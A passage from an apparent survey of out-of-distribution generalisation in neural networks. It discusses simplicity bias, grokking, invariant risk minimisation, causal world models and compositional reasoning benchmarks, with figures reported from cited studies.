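More data can also harm out-of-distribution generalisation. Marty and colleagues consider a case where the reliable cue is not the most accurate one on the training data, for instance because some labels are wrong. The images might also contain complicated marks that reveal each image's source, and knowing the source might help to predict the label. A rule that uses these marks takes longer to describe, and with little data its better predictions don't make up for the extra length. With enough data they do, and the learner switches to this rule, which fails on images from a new source. The learner therefore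 uses the reliable cue only when it has an intermediate amount of data.

### A test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on small networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The images contained up to three cues: the shape of the digit, its colour, and a pattern in the last column of pixels that revealed which of two sources the image came from. Green meant a low digit in one source and a high digit in the other.

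In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same source, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels, while shape predicted all of them. In another, the sources were equally common, so colour was useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted only 85% of them. A network could still predict every label, including the flipped ones, by memorising all 100 source patterns and combining the source with the colour.

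To predict the switching points they needed a value for $L(p)$. They trained networks on growing datasets in which only one cue was informative, and added up the extra penalty that the networks paid on new examples before they reached their final level:

$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the network after training on the first $i-1$ examples. By this measure, a cue is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

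They then trained new networks on images that combined the competing cues, and tested them on images in which only one cue matched the answer. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape in the first experiment and from shape to source patterns in the second. Across all the variants they tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding more patterns to memorise delayed the switch from shape to source patterns. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks switched gradually because a real network can rely partly on each cue.

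This is a rare successful forecast of behaviour on OOD inputs. However, the researchers knew every cue in advance and could build a dataset to measure each one, which nobody can do for the text of the web. They also measured simplicity by training networks of the same kind, so their result shows that when data are scarce, a network relies on the cues it learns quickly in isolation, but not that networks prefer short programs in some more absolute sense.

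### From memorised answers to a general rule

A similar calculation applies to memorisation. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a network learns division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 96 that starts again at 0 after 96. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 questions, and the network trains on 30% of them, or about 2,800. Storing one answer takes 6.6 bits, so storing all the training answers takes about 18,000 bits. That total grows with each further example, while the length of a rule for division stays fixed.

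A network trained on this task first memorises the training questions, answering them perfectly but doing badly on the others. If training continues for long enough, its accuracy on the other questions rises too, often abruptly. Alethea Power and colleagues described this delayed improvement in 2022 and called it grokking.

Description length gives a reason for a network to end up with the rule, but not for it to memorise first. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation in which the network contains two circuits, groups of parameters that work together to produce an answer. One memorises and the other applies the rule. The memorising circuit is quicker to learn, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at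 every step and so favours the general circuit in the long run. The memorising circuit also needs larger parameters for each extra example, while the general one doesn't, so Varma and colleagues concluded that networks should memorise when the training set is below a certain size. When they continued training grokked networks on a small enough set, the networks went back to memorising.

The explanation assumes that the general circuit is slower to learn, and researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Efficiency here means small parameter values, which is different from a short program or a large share of parameter settings. The more important limit for OOD inputs is that the unseen questions are a random 70% of the same table, so no kind of question is missing from training. Grokking shows that a network can replace memorised answers with a rule, but not whether the rule would extend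 to a whole row of the table that was missing from training.

### One maths rule for two languages

Suppose the training data do contain some French maths. To use invented figures, say a rule for arithmetic takes 1,000 bits to describe and the number words of each language take 200. A model that uses one arithmetic rule for both languages then takes 1,000 + 200 + 200 = 1,400 bits, while a model with a separate rule for each language takes 2,400.

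When the French maths cell is empty, the comparison is much closer, because $g$ needs no rule for French maths. The result then depends on what else the model has to learn. French stories mention ages, prices and dates, so a model that predicts them well may already encode the French number words. If it does, $f$ needs no extra bits, while $g$ needs an extra condition to stop the arithmetic rule from applying to French. But if the French stories hardly ever mention numbers, $f$ needs 200 bits for words that never reduce its training penalty, and $g$ is simpler.

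The shape rule eventually beat the background rule because it made fewer errors. But $f$ and $g$ have equal losses on the training distribution, so the denominator of $N^*$ is zero, there is no switching point, and only $L(p)$ separates the two models.

$L(p)$ also depends on the description language. In English, "maths" is shorter than "maths in English". But a language could have the single word "anglomaths" for maths in English and no word for maths in general, and in that language $g$ would have the shorter definition. For programming languages such disagreements are limited, because a program written for one computer will run on another if we add an interpreter. The shortest descriptions in two languages therefore differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter. That difference hardly matters when comparing descriptions whose lengths are millions of bits apart. But if the interpreter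 takes 500 bits and $f$ and $g$ differ by 10 bits in one language, the limit does not tell us which is shorter in the other.

### Evidence from random networks

A network's design defines its own description language, in which $f$ has length $-\log_2 V(f)$. Researchers can study this language by choosing the network's parameters at random many times and recording the resulting function each time, without any training.

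Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that the share of parameter settings that produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude between functions, and falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer. Random parameters therefore tend to produce simple functions. Chris Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. When they moved networks towards what they call a chaotic regime, the bias towards simple functions weakened and the networks did worse on new data. Because the researchers changed the bias, this is better evidence than a correlation that the bias helps networks generalise. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) review these experiments in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

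A very crude learning method shows how a bias of this kind could help. The method tries random parameters until the network fits all the training data. If one in a million parameter settings gives the right function, the method needs at most about a million guesses on average. It has in effect chosen from about a million candidates, however many parameters the network has, so the bound for a finite set of candidates applies again. The argument works only if a large share of parameter settings gives the right function, and the simplicity bias makes this so when that function is simple.

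Earlier comparisons of this crude method with ordinary training had given conflicting results. One team, using up to 32 training examples, found that random parameters that fitted the data did worse on new data than trained ones. Another team, using much more data, found that typical parameter settings with a low training error did about as well as trained ones or better. Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of sizes in between. Guessing is impractical with that many examples, so they used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They compared the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting settings with the result of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps. The table gives their results for the smallest of three networks on ten kinds of image, with accuracies in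 per cent.

| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent's advantage shrank from about 30 points to 14 on the digits and from 27 to 9 on the clothing. For a deeper network on the digits, however, it grew from 8 to 13 points between 300 and 600 examples. The experiments used parameters with only two possible values, which made counting feasible but is unlike ordinary practice.

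Given these results, the volume hypothesis is a partial explanation. The network's design accounts for much of the generalisation, but the training program also selects unusually good solutions, especially when data are scarce. Pakman and colleagues add that how well a solution generalises depends on the test as well as the training set. A setting that is good on further English problems may be bad on French ones, so a count of good settings made with one test distribution can't simply be applied to another.

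### The dispute over short programs

Even if networks do prefer simple functions, it remains to be explained why simple functions should be right. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend short programs as the most basic answer available. One might hope to learn from past problems which kind of rule to prefer. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this is another learning problem, with the past problems as its examples, so the no-free-lunch argument applies to it again. Some bias must be in place before any data arrive. They argue for Solomonoff's prior because of a guarantee that it offers. Suppose that a predictor $\nu$ has a description of $k$ bits. Solomonoff's method includes $\nu$ among its candidates with a weight of $2^{-k}$, so $M(x)\ge 2^{-k}\nu(x)$, and therefore

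$$-\log_2 M(x)\le -\log_2\nu(x)+k.$$

On any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, the total penalty of Solomonoff's method exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most $k$ bits. If a 100-bit program predicts the data perfectly, the method's total penalty is at most 100 bits, whether it makes a thousand predictions or a billion.

They deal with the choice of description language by measuring length relative to what the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy needs only a few words to point to it. They prove that, apart from a constant, another predictor can beat Solomonoff's method only to the extent that the predictor's code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. In the French example, the shared rule could be short if the vantage point included a bilingual dictionary, because the rule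 could look up the French number words.

The guarantee is less useful for OOD inputs than it seems, because it limits the total penalty but not when it occurs. The method might incur almost no penalty on a billion English problems, then nearly all of the 100 bits on the first French ones. That would be enough for it to do no better than a coin toss on nearly 100 yes-or-no questions. It would recover, but only because it receives the right answer after each prediction, and a model in use often doesn't receive that feedback.

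Solomonoff's method is also impossible to compute, so its relevance to real networks depends on how well they approximate it. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence on this as preliminary. They cite a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large region of parameter space corresponds to functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They leave open whether this preference extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training.

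Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that recent explanations of deep learning based on simplicity are missing an important step. Classical learning theory supports a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, but that version concerns sets of models. A small set of candidates has a good guarantee about performance on new data, even if each candidate is extremely complicated. The recent explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the single model that training returns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting this property to good performance on new data. They argue that using the word "simplicity" for both hides the difference, and makes a substantial assumption about which models are good look like an application of a proven principle.

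One standard theorem may seem to supply the missing connection. In the form given by Yang and colleagues, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ that fits $n$ independent training examples perfectly satisfies

$$R_P(h)\le\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|h|$ is the length of its description in bits. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, a 100-bit model has a risk of at most 0.74%, and a 1,000-bit model has a risk of at most 7%. Shorter models do get better guarantees. But the theorem holds for any description language fixed before the data arrive, including the one with the word "anglomaths". It gives a useful number only if the chosen language happens to have short descriptions for models that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about a related family of bounds, and conclude that these rely on an assumption about the learning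 problem. Like the ordinary guarantee, the theorem also covers only $R_P$.

Both sides accept that data alone cannot justify a bias and that simplicity depends on the language of description. Ebtekar and colleagues hold that preferring short programs is the only known answer to the regress of learning how to learn. Sterkenburg and colleagues want to know why the bias succeeds, which the lack of an alternative does not explain. They consider the reply that the world itself is simple, but find that metaphysical claim too strong to serve as an explanation. They also discuss the possibility that people collect and arrange data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. This fits a curated set of labelled images better than text gathered in bulk from the internet.

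Without a theorem, experiments can still show whether a given measure of simplicity correlates with good performance. Zhang and colleagues recorded how a network's output changed as its input moved in a straight line from one example to another, and fitted a polynomial to that output. Their measure, the effective degree, is $\sum_k k\,|c_k|$, where $c_k$ is the coefficient of the term of degree $k$, so an output with more bends tends to have a higher effective degree. Across 27 training set-ups for an image classifier, networks with a lower effective degree had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Penalising a high effective degree during training also improved results in several tasks. This is good evidence that smoothness helps on images of the same kind as the training images. But a shortcut can also be smooth, in which case a preference for smoothness works against learning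 the right rule.

### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

Yang and colleagues built such a case for their chain-of-thought learner, which reads everything it has written, and their recursive learner, which solves each subtask in isolation and passes only the answer back. Both were Transformers with six layers and about 10 million parameters, trained on the same calculations. They had to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. In this example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

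On new expressions from the training distribution, the recursive learner needed fewer examples to become accurate, but the chain-of-thought learner caught up as the training set grew. Yang and colleagues prove that a Transformer that reads the whole text can find the part that belongs to the current subtask and ignore the rest, using only a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The right rule is therefore not much longer for the learner that reads everything, so the two guarantees are close, which explains the small difference between the learners.

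They then trained both learners on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

A long calculation consists mostly of short subtasks like those in training, so the recursive learner rarely gets unfamiliar input. Its accuracy fell in the last row partly because some subtasks were longer than any in training. When the researchers left those out, its accuracy rose to 85%.

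Both networks had a separate set of learned parameters for each position in the text, and the chain-of-thought learner had no training on positions beyond the limit. This may explain part of its collapse, so the collapse alone does not prove that it used a shortcut.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested directly for shortcuts. They planted a signal in the training data that always agreed with the right answer, and broke the agreement in the test. In one version, the network works out a hidden value $z$ through a long series of steps, squares it twice, then adds a number $Y$. In training, the researchers always chose $Y$ so that the final answer was $z$ again. If $z$ is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which becomes 1, and $Y$ is 2, so the answer is 3. In the test, $Y$ could be any digit. With $Y=5$ the right answer is 6, but a network that has learned to copy $z$ still answers 3.

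In this version, the chain-of-thought learner was perfect on the training distribution, but in the test it got 7% of the answers right and gave the value of $z$ in 93% of cases. The recursive learner, which had no access to $z$ during the final addition, got 87% right. Across six such tasks, the chain-of-thought learner scored between 0.3% and 15% in the test and gave the shortcut answer in 70% to 99% of cases, while the recursive learner scored between 86% and 99.7%.

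Yang and colleagues attribute these results to simplicity bias. The right rule requires finding the two numbers in the current subtask and adding them, while the shortcut only requires copying a digit that appears earlier in the text. Both fit the training data perfectly, so a method that minimises description length returns the shorter one. The networks' answers are consistent with this explanation, although the researchers did not measure how long either rule is for a Transformer.

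They also prove a general result about such cases. Suppose that the learner that reads everything finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subtask. Then, for at least one subtask in the training data, removing the surrounding text changes the rule's answer. Otherwise, the same rule applied to the subtasks alone would still fit the training data, so there would be an equally short rule that reads only the current subtask, which contradicts the assumption. The learner therefore fails on a subtask that it solved during training, only because the surrounding text is different.

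Hiding the surrounding text prevents this failure only if the subtask does not also reveal the signal. The double squaring was meant to ensure this. Because 3 and 7 both lead to 1, the learner cannot work backwards to $z$. When Yang and colleagues tried a version in which each result corresponded to a single value of $z$, the recursive learner could learn the shortcut too.

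## Relations that stay the same across environments

The signal that Yang and colleagues planted agreed with the right answer throughout the training data, so nothing in the data showed that it was a shortcut. If the data had come from several sources, and the signal had been less reliable in some of them, that difference would have shown it. An environment is a source or condition with its own distribution. A relation between a feature of the input and the right answer is invariant if it is the same in every environment. The invariance principle is that a model will generalise to new environments if it relies only on invariant relations.

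Causal relations are the main candidates for relations that stay the same across environments. A falling barometer predicts rain only if nobody tampers with the needle. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, explain that a causal model's predictions generally still hold after someone intervenes on the inputs or changes the whole environment, while a non-causal model's predictions can be very wrong. They used this property to look for causes, by collecting the models whose accuracy stays the same across settings. Later researchers used it to look for models that generalise.

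### What a second environment reveals

A network trained to tell cows from camels may rely on the background, as with the water birds and land birds. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pastures, and 90% in another's. The relation between background and animal then differs between the two collections, while the relation between shape and animal stays the same. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* and point out that the usual practice of shuffling all the data together destroys the information about which relations differ.

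They also give a case that is small enough to calculate. Three quantities arise in order, where $N(0,v)$ is random noise with variance $v$:

$$X_1\leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,1).$$

Suppose we want to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$, and $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction from both variables changes from $0.09X_1+0.91X_2$ in the first environment to $0.05X_1+0.95X_2$ in the second. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ in both environments.

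On the training data, the invariant rule has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the rules that use $X_2$ have an error of about 1. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the data, therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$. If someone fixes $X_2$ at a million, its predictions are off by more than 900,000, while the invariant rule, being causal, is as accurate as before. Always predicting zero would also be invariant, so a useful training method has to reward accuracy as well as invariance.

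### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed such a method and called it invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It divides a model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$, which turns the representation into an answer. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

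$R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$, so minimising the sum alone is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment. The constraint is that, given the representation, the same classifier must be optimal in each environment. A representation that contains only the animal's shape satisfies this constraint, but one that includes the background violates it because the best weight for the background differs between the two countries.

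Checking the constraint would require a separate optimisation in each environment for every candidate $\Phi$, so in practice they minimise

$$\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ computes the model's whole output, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The derivative shows whether scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would lower the risk in environment $e$. If it would, the model is not optimal for that environment, and the squared derivative adds an invariance penalty. The weight of this penalty is $\lambda$, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training.

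### Coloured digits

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues used an earlier version of Marty and colleagues' task of telling low digits from high ones. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicted only 75% of them. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, with exceptions in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicted 80% and 90% of the training labels but only 10% of the test labels.

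| Training | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

A network that predicts from colour alone, and gives its answer a probability of 85% (the average reliability of colour), is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, with derivatives of 0.087 and −0.087. Its risks in the two environments add up to 0.845, and the squared derivatives, which form the invariance penalty, add up to 0.015. A network that predicts from shape, with a probability of 75%, has a higher total risk of 1.125 but no invariance penalty. The shape network therefore has the lower objective of the two once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

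The flipped labels make this a hard case for ordinary training. Without them, shape would predict every label, and training to minimise average loss would favour shape over colour. The result shows that IRM can discard a cue that is more accurate than the right one on all the training data, if the cue's reliability varies between environments.

### How many environments, and how different

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed when invariant risk minimisation (IRM) works. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation between the label and $d_e$ environmental features varies across environments. If the representation is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, the best solution to the IRM objective uses environmental features.

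Suppose greenness and brightness are both shortcuts and equally noisy everywhere. In one country, cow photographs score 2 points more than camel photographs on greenness and 1 point more on brightness. In another country, the gaps are 1 and 2. Each cue varies, but their sum has a gap of 3 in both countries, so it looks invariant. In a new country with gaps of −2 and −1, the sum would indicate the wrong animal. Real images may have thousands of such features.

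Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a worse failure is possible with non-linear representations. Their predictor uses only the invariant features on inputs near the training environments, and all the features everywhere else. Its invariance penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so it scores almost the same on the objective as the right predictor. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the correlations reverse, its accuracy can be close to zero. Like model $g$, it is faultless on the training data and wrong elsewhere. The proof does not show that training would find such a predictor, so the outcome for a real network again depends on its inductive bias.

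More recent work puts less emphasis on the number of environments. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a number $\gamma$ to measure how differently the environments affect the shortcut features. If $\gamma$ is zero, it may be impossible to identify the invariant features even with unlimited data. In one linear setting, where the environments vary every shortcut enough, the number of examples needed from each of $E$ environments is proportional to $1/(E\gamma^2)$. Doubling the number of environments then halves the examples needed from each and leaves the total unchanged, while doubling $\gamma$ cuts the total to a quarter.

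*Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) describes tests on coloured digits in which colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the hardest test environment. Adding a training environment where colour matched the label somewhat less often left a large gap between accuracy in that test environment and typical accuracy. Adding one where colour usually contradicted the label made the gap much smaller, but the test was then less novel because the added environment resembled it.

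Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data are enough to identify the invariant feature, and an exhaustive search finds it, but no fast algorithm can. This result concerns worst cases and depends on an unproved assumption about the difficulty of a related problem. It may still be one reason why invariance methods help in some experiments and not in others.

### The comparison with ordinary training

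Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's four inventors, compared it with its rivals under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods on seven collections of images. One collection, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. Averaged over all seven collections, ordinary training scored 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the results earlier papers had reported for specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected this was due to a larger network, careful tuning, and training on altered copies of the images.

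They also identified a practical difficulty in choosing $\lambda$. Without data from the test environment, people usually pick the value that gives the best accuracy on unused examples from the training environments. This assumes that the training and test distributions are similar, as the domain-adaptation bound does. On the coloured digits, it favours networks that use colour. IRM then scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over which environment served as the test. When they chose the settings by looking at the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could therefore discard the colour, but they could not tell which settings would achieve this from accuracy in training.

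Later comparisons have mostly agreed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that researchers saw similar patterns on WILDS, a set of tests based on real-world data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before 2020 to inconsistent evaluation. Some newer methods score higher than ordinary training. In a table of PACS results in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training averages 83.8%, IRM 81.1% and the best method 87.3%. Such gains are hard to interpret because a better network can raise scores as much as a better method. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard comparison also does not control for pretraining, which may already have given a network information about the test environment.

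Another objection is that discarding everything that varies across environments can waste useful information. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that features specific to one environment can help reduce error in a new one.

The principle still has defenders. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) imagines a language model whose training text repeatedly states that the capital of France is Berlin. Training for high likelihood makes the model more likely to answer "Berlin", and the paper argues instead for relations that survive a change of distribution. However, *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) notes that researchers designed invariance methods mainly for classifying images and tables. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text classification, but the researchers created its training environments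 by deliberately varying the strength of the shortcuts. A developer with a mass of web text doesn't know which shortcuts to vary. As Zhao points out, a shortcut that doesn't vary across the chosen environments will also look invariant, and in large networks IRM is only one bias among many.

### What a robust agent must have learned

A system that generalises widely may have to know about causes, even though a training method that aims for invariance may fail. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem to this effect that holds however the agent is designed or trained. An agent here makes decisions to maximise a utility, and its regret is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible decisions. If its regret is small after each of a large set of changes to its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct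 an approximate causal model of that environment. The reconstruction is exact for everything that affects the utility when regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when regret is small.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 50%. We tell it that somebody will make it rain on a randomly chosen share $q$ of days and leave the weather alone on the others. If the natural chance of rain is $p$, the chance of rain is now $q+(1-q)p$. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when $q$ rises above 0.375, $p$ must be 0.2. We could learn how air pressure affects rain by asking similar questions about changes in pressure.

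The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Labelling a picture meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- Some change in the environment would change which decision is best.
- The agent copes with changes to every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of changes. Each change alters a variable in a way that does not depend on the other variables.
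- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes with unannounced changes must have learned at least as much.
- The variables include all common causes and have finitely many values, and their probabilities are not among certain finely tuned exceptions.

The theorem would apply only to a language model that is robust to the whole set of changes, so it does not show that any existing one has learned a causal model of the world. Success on a few unfamiliar kinds of input is much weaker evidence of a causal model than such robustness would be. The theorem also does not show that training on text can make a model this robust. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not identify one, and one generally cannot tell from data from a single distribution even whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$. Finally,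 the theorem concerns only what one could work out from the agent's decisions, so it does not locate a causal diagram inside a network.

A chatbot's replies also influence what its user writes next, which violates the first assumption. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

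### Each language as an environment

In Barak's example, English and French can be treated as two environments. The relation between a maths question's meaning and its answer is invariant, but the relation between its written characters and its answer changes because of differences such as the decimal comma. A model that followed the invariance principle would therefore need a representation $\Phi$ that encodes what a question means in either language, followed by a single way of solving it. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) formulates IRM for a language model in these terms, with the body of the network as $\Phi$, the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, as $w$, and types of reasoning error as the environments. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the environments are different wordings of the same request, which is closer to a change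 of language.

If training produced such a representation and it covered French questions, the principle predicts that the model would solve them about as well as English ones. The exceptions would be questions whose words or notation it misread. However, the three filled cells of the table give IRM no reason to choose this model. For the losses in common use, Arjovsky and colleagues show that invariance amounts to the condition

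$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every representation $h$ that occurs in both environments $e$ and $e'$. The French environment contains only stories. There are no French maths questions whose answers IRM could compare with the English ones, so the condition places no limit on how the model treats them.

The practical objective cannot separate models $f$ and $g$ either. If they give the same output on every training document, they have the same risk and the same derivative in each environment, so their totals are equal for every value of $\lambda$.

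Adding German stories and German maths would help only indirectly. It would rule out a model that solves maths only in English, and favour one that handles English and German questions the same way. But a model that solves maths in English and German and treats every French text as a story would still have the same total as $f$. Simplicity bias might make this special treatment of French less likely, but that is a separate assumption.

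Arjovsky and colleagues recognised that environments are difficult to handle when their inputs do not overlap. They suggested assuming that the invariant rule has a simple structure, perhaps one made of parts that a model can learn from some inputs and reuse on others.

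## Recombining what was learned separately

Arjovsky and colleagues suggested that a rule made of reusable parts could apply to inputs that no training environment contains. Composition means solving a new case by combining rules or skills learned separately. It could explain a lot of OOD success because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. For example, five operations can form 5⁹, or about two million, different chains of nine steps. A learner that has mastered the five operations and can apply them in sequence could carry out every chain without having to practise each one.

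He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describe a task as a graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that $v$ needs the output of $u$. The input $x_v$ and output $z_v$ of a node are

$$x_v=\psi_v\big(\ell_v,(z_u)_{u\to v}\big),\qquad z_v=f_{\kappa(v)}(x_v).$$

Here $f_{\kappa(v)}$ is the skill, $\ell_v$ is what the problem specifies for this step, and $\psi_v$ assembles the skill's input from earlier results. To compute double(3) + square(2), a model doubles 3 to get 6, squares 2 to get 4, and then must fetch both results before adding them. A model could therefore have learned every $f$ and still fail because it gets $\psi$ wrong, for example by adding 6 to 2.

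### Three tests of composition

The simplest test pairs known parts in a new way, such as maths in French, and researchers call success on it systematicity. Another test keeps the parts but makes the chain longer, which researchers call productivity. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, point out that a longer text is not always a harder problem, since a short logic puzzle may need many more reasoning steps than a long row of identical letters. They propose testing models on problems whose solutions are more complex than any in training. The third test uses problems that the known parts cannot solve, or could solve only with an impractical amount of work, so the model has to find a new strategy.

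Neural networks did poorly in early tests on new combinations. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of commands such as "walk twice" that a network had to translate into sequences of actions. In one experiment the training data included many longer commands with other verbs, but "jump" appeared only on its own. The networks failed on almost every longer command containing "jump".

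In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a large pretrained language model 14 worked examples of how to break a command into shorter ones. The model solved at least 99% of SCAN, including commands longer than the examples, compared with 16% when the examples showed ordinary chains of thought. SCAN is therefore no longer evidence that neural networks can't compose. But the result does not show that learning the parts is enough, because people supplied the method of decomposition and the model had learned from far more text than Lake and Baroni's networks.

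### The OMEGA benchmark

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a maths benchmark with a separate set of problems for each of the three tests. Programs generate the problems from 40 templates, so the researchers can control what a model is fine-tuned on.

The exploratory problems are more complex versions of the training problems. For example, a model trained to count rectangles inside an octagon must count them inside a twelve-sided figure.

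The compositional problems need two skills that the model has practised separately. For example, a model that has practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials has to find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factorise into $(x^3-1)(x^2+1)$ and $(x^2-4)(x^2+1)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$.

In the transformative problems, the practised method fails or becomes impractical. In training, a model can solve polynomial equations by trying fractions as possible roots. The test includes $x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$, which has no rational root. Substituting $x=t-2/t$ turns the equation into $t^5-32/t^5=4$, a quadratic in $t^5$ with the solution $t^5=8$. This gives the root $x=2^{3/5}-2^{2/5}$, or about 0.196.

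Sun and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. On exploratory logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels of complexity and reached 83% at higher levels. Geometry accuracy rose by 31 percentage points at the trained levels but only 8 beyond them. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3%, even when training included problems just one level easier.

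Gains on compositional problems were smaller. Accuracy on one of the separate skills, counting regions in rotated polygons, rose from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on problems that combined two skills typically rose by less than 6 percentage points. The trained model often scored zero on transformative problems. In one case, training lowered accuracy on unusual matrix problems from 70% to 40%, perhaps because it strengthened a method that did not suit them.

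Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025 without further training. Accuracy was near 100% on the simplest problems and fell towards zero as complexity increased. Some models found the right answer early, then abandoned it while checking. These models are now too old to show how well the best current ones would do.

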